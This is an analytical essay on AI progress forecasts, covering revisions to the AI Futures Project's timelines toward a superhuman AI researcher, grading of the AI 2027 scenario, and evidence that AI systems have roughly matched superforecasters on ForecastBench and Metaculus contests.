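Less than three months after that verdict on his instinct, on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A superhuman AI researcher is a much higher bar than an automated coder, because a company would have to prefer using only AI researchers to employing the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, coding automation will probably come well before 2030, and Lifland's original models will have been closer to the truth than his corrections to them.

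METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic was progressing, and how much of that was due to AI, to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

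They produced new dates with several simple extrapolations. Extrapolating the trend in research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. Staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027. They also filtered the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November. The median date in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because it implies slower growth between the two months.

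Filtering is a standard way to update a simulation, but it is less reliable when so few simulated futures match. Fewer than 4% of the futures simulated from Kokotajlo's inputs had a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Those futures match because of unusual combinations of inputs, while the real speed-up may have a cause that the model doesn't contain. Lifland and colleagues looked for such causes and reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, because the low end of METR's range implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.24.

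The agreement among the new methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use either Anthropic's data or METR's judgement of those data. Mother Jones reports that even Cotra, who shares much of the alarm, agrees that the debate most needs far more and better concrete evidence. Zvi agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

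### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* includes enough numerical predictions for its authors to compare it with actual events. They graded the 2025 predictions and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some of those on computing power, so the higher estimate doesn't by itself show that progress was getting closer to the scenario's pace.

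The 65% average also hides large differences. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's effect on research productivity was at only 17% of the predicted level, and revenue was at 80%. A commenter who appears to be one of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Todd's figures support this, since Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 was well above that of the scenario's largest company.

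Lifland and colleagues explain that the 17% figure was so low partly because they had revised their estimate of productivity at the scenario's starting date, so both the baseline and the outcome had changed. By November they judged that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Critics can't check this judgement against a public record, as they can with revenue.

Some of the scenario's predictions were more clearly wrong, such as that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together and make computing power a priority by mid-2026, which it apparently hadn't done. The scenario's largest numerical miss was on a survey measure of public interest in AI.

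### Naam's nine minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that none of these measures captures what matters, which is whether AI can do real research work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. The 80% success horizon is about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

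Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that specialists might work up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, gaps of factors of about three and four would remain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which predates Naam's article, gives a similar estimate, with horizons two to three times shorter on randomly chosen company tasks than on METR's tasks. However, the Redwood figure is for 50% success, so the match may be a coincidence.

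The 2025 timelines model also included some allowance for this problem. When Lifland converted a six-month requirement for real work into ten years on METR's scale, he assumed a 20-fold gap. A 33-fold gap is 0.7 doublings larger, which would delay his forecast by only about three months at a doubling time of 4.5 months. The larger gap would affect Jurkovic's forecast much more, since his requirement was just 1.5 months.

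A growing gap would be more serious, because no fixed allowance would stay large enough. Naam finds that the gap widened at OpenAI between June and October, while Redwood's author didn't think it was growing quickly. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it is growing. Staff may also give AI harder or vaguer work as it improves, which would hold down the measured horizon even if AI were getting better at the same tasks.

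The same AI systems can therefore look ahead of the scenario or hopelessly behind it.

| Outcome | Reality compared with *AI 2027* | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the scenario's measures | 70% to 90% of its pace | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 |
| AI's effect on the pace of research | five months ahead | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Length of real research tasks | less than a hundredth as long | Naam, November 2026 |

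The choice of tasks alone can produce most of this spread. The Redwood author expected horizons to be four times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, but found them to be about 20 times longer. Combined with his estimate for company tasks, this makes the horizon on easily checked work 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary company work. An AI developer can gain a lot from easily checked work, for example by having AI optimise code against an automatic test, so Naam's short horizons and METR's doubled pace of progress could both be right.

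### When the model agrees with its authors

In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. But he chose them all with the same general picture of how fast AI was moving, and anyone who expects automation soon will tend to choose a high current uplift, a short doubling time and a low requirement. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his inputs.

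Kokotajlo then adopted the model's date as his own forecast, moving it one month earlier to reflect the grading of the scenario. His forecast can't confirm the model because it comes almost entirely from the model, and the encompassing test would have only a one-month difference to use. Lifland's disagreement with his own model in 2025 was more informative because it added a second prediction that could turn out to be more or less accurate than the model's.

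The model's clearest test so far came in November, when METR supplied a number that the modelers hadn't chosen and that the model had given less than a 4% chance. They kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that didn't fit the number. The filtered version predicts a superhuman AI researcher around February 2027, so we should soon be able to judge whether that was a good decision.

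## When AI would match superforecasters: a straight line against a panel

Most of the AI Futures Project's dates are still ahead, but people can already check a simpler forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute made in October 2025. The institute extended a straight line to estimate when AI systems would predict events as well as superforecasters, and got November 2026. Its expert panel expected this to take until 2028 or later. In July 2026 the institute concluded that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, so the straight line was much closer than the panel, although the institute's test for a match was weak.

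### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a test made up entirely of questions about the future, so no AI system can have seen the answers in training. Every two weeks, AI systems give probabilities for several hundred yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data on subjects such as share prices, armed conflict and swimming records. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

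*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024. The institute compares AI systems with the median of their forecasts. Newer systems have answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust everyone's Brier scores for difficulty.

For a market question, the adjustment subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gave an event a 60% chance, a forecaster gave it 70%, and it happened. Her adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, which is negative because she beat the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how other forecasters did. The institute then adds back the average difficulty, so that the published scores look like ordinary Brier scores, and gives the two types of question equal weight.

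### The line to November 2026

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131, and the best model at the time, GPT-4.5 from February 2025, scored 0.101. They fitted a straight line to the models' scores, which improved by 0.016 a year, and projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval of December 2025 to January 2028. Informal guesses differed much more. The forecaster Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

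This was a fairly short extrapolation, since the models had already improved by 0.030 and had 0.020 to go. Separate lines for each type of question gave earlier dates, June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. The overall date was probably later because no single model led on both types. OpenAI's o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions.

GPT-4.5 led on market questions because it copied market prices. Its prompt included a recent price for each question, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The line therefore reflected both how well models forecast and how well they repeated other people's forecasts.

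Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds repeated the calculation with newer systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The gap had shrunk to 0.017, and the projected date was still November 2026. Metaculus (2026) extended a straight line on its own benchmark and projected that AI would pass its Pros, a selected group of top forecasters, in mid-2027. That is about seven months later for nearly the same milestone. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, attributes the difference partly to the questions, because Metaculus also includes numeric and multiple-choice ones.

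### The panel's later dates

On 23 February 2026, the institute published forecasts from LEAP, its expert panel, of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The panelists probably answered after the October line came out, so they could have started from it and chosen later dates.

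Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's blog post, which called superforecasters the most bullish group. The post mentioned a debate about what the milestone would mean but left out the reasons given in the full report. Some respondents pointed out that the human score came from one survey in 2024, and that quick access to data helps more than judgement on many questions. Another argued that with so many AI systems trying every two weeks, one would eventually pass by chance.

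These are reasonable objections to treating the milestone as proof that AI forecasts better than people, but they don't make "most bullish" wrong as a description of the dates. Not all the superforecasters expected an easy win for AI. One wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard".

### Which kind of parity AI reached

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts a system from the start-up Cassi AI at the top, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also level with superforecasters. The institute counted a system as level if its overall score was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others; a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence that a system was less accurate. The institute did not claim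 that any system had a better overall score.

A forecaster can pass this kind of test simply because there are too few questions to reveal a difference. In a Metaculus tournament in late 2024, a team of bots scored 8.9 points below a team of Pros, with a 95% interval of −18.8 to 1. That result counts as parity under the institute's criterion, but the Pros clearly won each of the next two quarters.

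On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters for the first time. Dominus calculates that the system's average squared error was 0.022 below the market's, while the superforecasters' was 0.017 below. The uncertainty in each figure is several times the difference between them, and the superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 resolved questions.

| Forecast | Date | Error if July 2026 counts as parity |
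|---|---|---|
| Straight line | November 2026 | 4 months late |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2028 | 1.5 to 2.4 years late |
| LEAP experts | 2030 | 3.5 to 4.4 years late |
| LEAP public | 2033 | 6.5 to 7.4 years late |

The table is somewhat unfair to the panel, which forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, not when the two would be too close to tell apart. The stricter criterion, beating the score, is not yet resolved. The straight line will still be closer than the superforecasters' median if an AI system takes a clear overall lead before about the middle of 2027.

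The line may also have been less accurate than it looks. Bastani and colleagues fitted it to language models with simple instructions and no access to news, while Cassi's system searches the web and combines several models. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that these additions help about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. If so, models without them would reach parity around April 2027, and the line would be five months early rather than four months late. Either error is small compared with the panel's.

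Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that the superforecasters in the 2024 survey worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating normally make them more accurate. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October article thought the benchmark was instead unfair to AI, because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should at least replace the two-year-old human score.

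### Two contests with current human forecasters

Metaculus already compares bots with people who answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, a team of ten bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten Pros over 99 questions, with an interval of −4.87 to 2.37, but nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

Extending the earlier results would not have predicted this one. In the four previous comparisons, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. A straight line through those scores gives about −30 for early 2026. The intervals around those scores were so wide that the bots' true level might not have changed over that year. ForecastBench's line did better partly because its scores came from many more questions.

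The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the cup that ended on 5 September 2026. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest lasted only four months. Entrants also earned more points the longer their forecasts stayed close to the truth, which probably favours a program that can revise every forecast every day.

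### Superforecasters on their own replacement

Superforecasters know what good forecasting takes, and many already use AI for research, but they also have a reason to hope it won't replace them. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of FutureSearch says the company's in-house superforecaster knows that "he's not secure in his job".

If self-interest had dominated, the superforecasters should have given a later date than the other groups, but they gave the earliest. They may have known more, or they may just have expected faster AI progress in general. When LEAP asked when METR's 80% time horizon would reach eight hours, the superforecasters also said 2028 and the experts also said 2030, even though being good at forecasting doesn't give anyone special knowledge of software tasks.

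Their late forecasts aren't good evidence of bias either, because the superforecasters on the panel also greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on FrontierMath, where their own work wasn't at stake.

Bias could have affected their view of the milestone's importance more than their forecast of its date, because it is convenient for a superforecaster to believe that an AI win wouldn't mean much. But other people can check that argument whatever the motive behind it. For example, Dominus tested whether the superforecasters' mix of market questions had distorted their score, and found that correcting for it changed the score by only 0.0006. The worry that a single system got lucky also looks weaker now that 17 submissions rank above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, though several come from the same developer.

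People who say that AI has caught up may have a stake as well. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, from Telling the Future, is by a writer who said in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters and changed his mind a year later. By then he was working with Preseen, a start-up that builds AI forecasters, which also gave him first-hand knowledge of what they can do. He reasoned that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it needs less of the hard-to-explain judgement that people use as a shortcut.

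One median per group on one question isn't enough to separate knowledge from bias. A better test would be to ask members of several professions when AI will match each profession. If insiders consistently gave later dates for their own work than outsiders did, and the outsiders turned out to be closer, that would point to bias.

### AI systems as the experts

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organiser could therefore replace a panel with a dozen AI systems. But if the systems share most of their errors, their combined forecasts may be little more informative than one, as with a human panel whose members all rely on the same chart.

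They could easily share errors, because many use the same few language models, search the same news and can read the same published trends. They can also find each other's forecasts, directly or through market prices. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders if the two are far apart. This step improved its score by nearly 0.01, so without it the system's gap to the superforecasters in early 2026 would have been about 0.027 instead of 0.017.

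Nobody appears to have published the correlation between the leading systems' errors. The nearest measurement is by Dominus, who finds that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench have a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine are above 0.99. If two systems each have a correlation of $r$ with the price on the same questions, their correlation with each other is at least

$$2r^2 - 1$$

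This is about 0.80 when $r$ is 0.95, and 0.96 when $r$ is 0.99. However, these are correlations between forecasts, and two excellent forecasters would agree closely even if their few errors were uncorrelated. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of human experts, so someone could measure how correlated the errors are once enough of its questions have resolved.

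In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, and combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2. Going from two bots to ten brought no clear gain. We would expect this if the bots' errors overlap, but the scores are noisy and each added bot had a weaker record. Some developers try to reduce the overlap. The maker of the tournament's best open-source bot, for example, included xAI's Grok because its forecasts differ more from those of other models.

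Human forecasters in the 2024 survey were also given market prices, but they seem to have added more information to those prices than models did. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, estimates that superforecasters added at least ten times as much as leading models. The estimate comes from the company's own preprint and relies on only one round of human forecasts. If it is right, the market price already contains nearly all the information in the models' forecasts, so asking several models adds little for someone who already knows the price.

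Shared errors would matter most in forecasts of technical progress. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models about scientific advances that came after their training data ended. The models were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen, and all six dated advances too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months. Averaging their dates would leave much of that error. Part of the error comes from the test itself, though. It included only advances that happened by March 2026, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would look late on a sample that leaves out everything that took longer.

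Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that both AI forecasters and the best human forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. This might be a large shared error that won't recur, or it might mean that historical base rates are a poor starting point for predicting AI progress. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system just raises its probabilities on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

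Alexander also lists kinds of questions that AI systems haven't yet been shown to forecast well. One is the conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. The institute tested these about a year before he wrote, and AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Causal forecasts, such as whether a Democratic win would cause a crash, are harder still, because a bad economy might cause both. To study them, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Forecasts over decades are untested, since nobody has had AI forecasters for long enough.

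AI systems have one advantage over people for checking a trend model. An organiser can run the same system with and without a particular source and measure how much its answer changes. ForecastBench already does this with market prices. According to Dominus, ForecastBench's baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price itself would score 70.9. The same experiment with METR's chart would show how much a system's forecast of the next time horizon depends on METR's trend, provided the organiser uses a model trained before the chart appeared. A newer model would have the trend in its training data, and instructing it to ignore the trend wouldn't reliably work.
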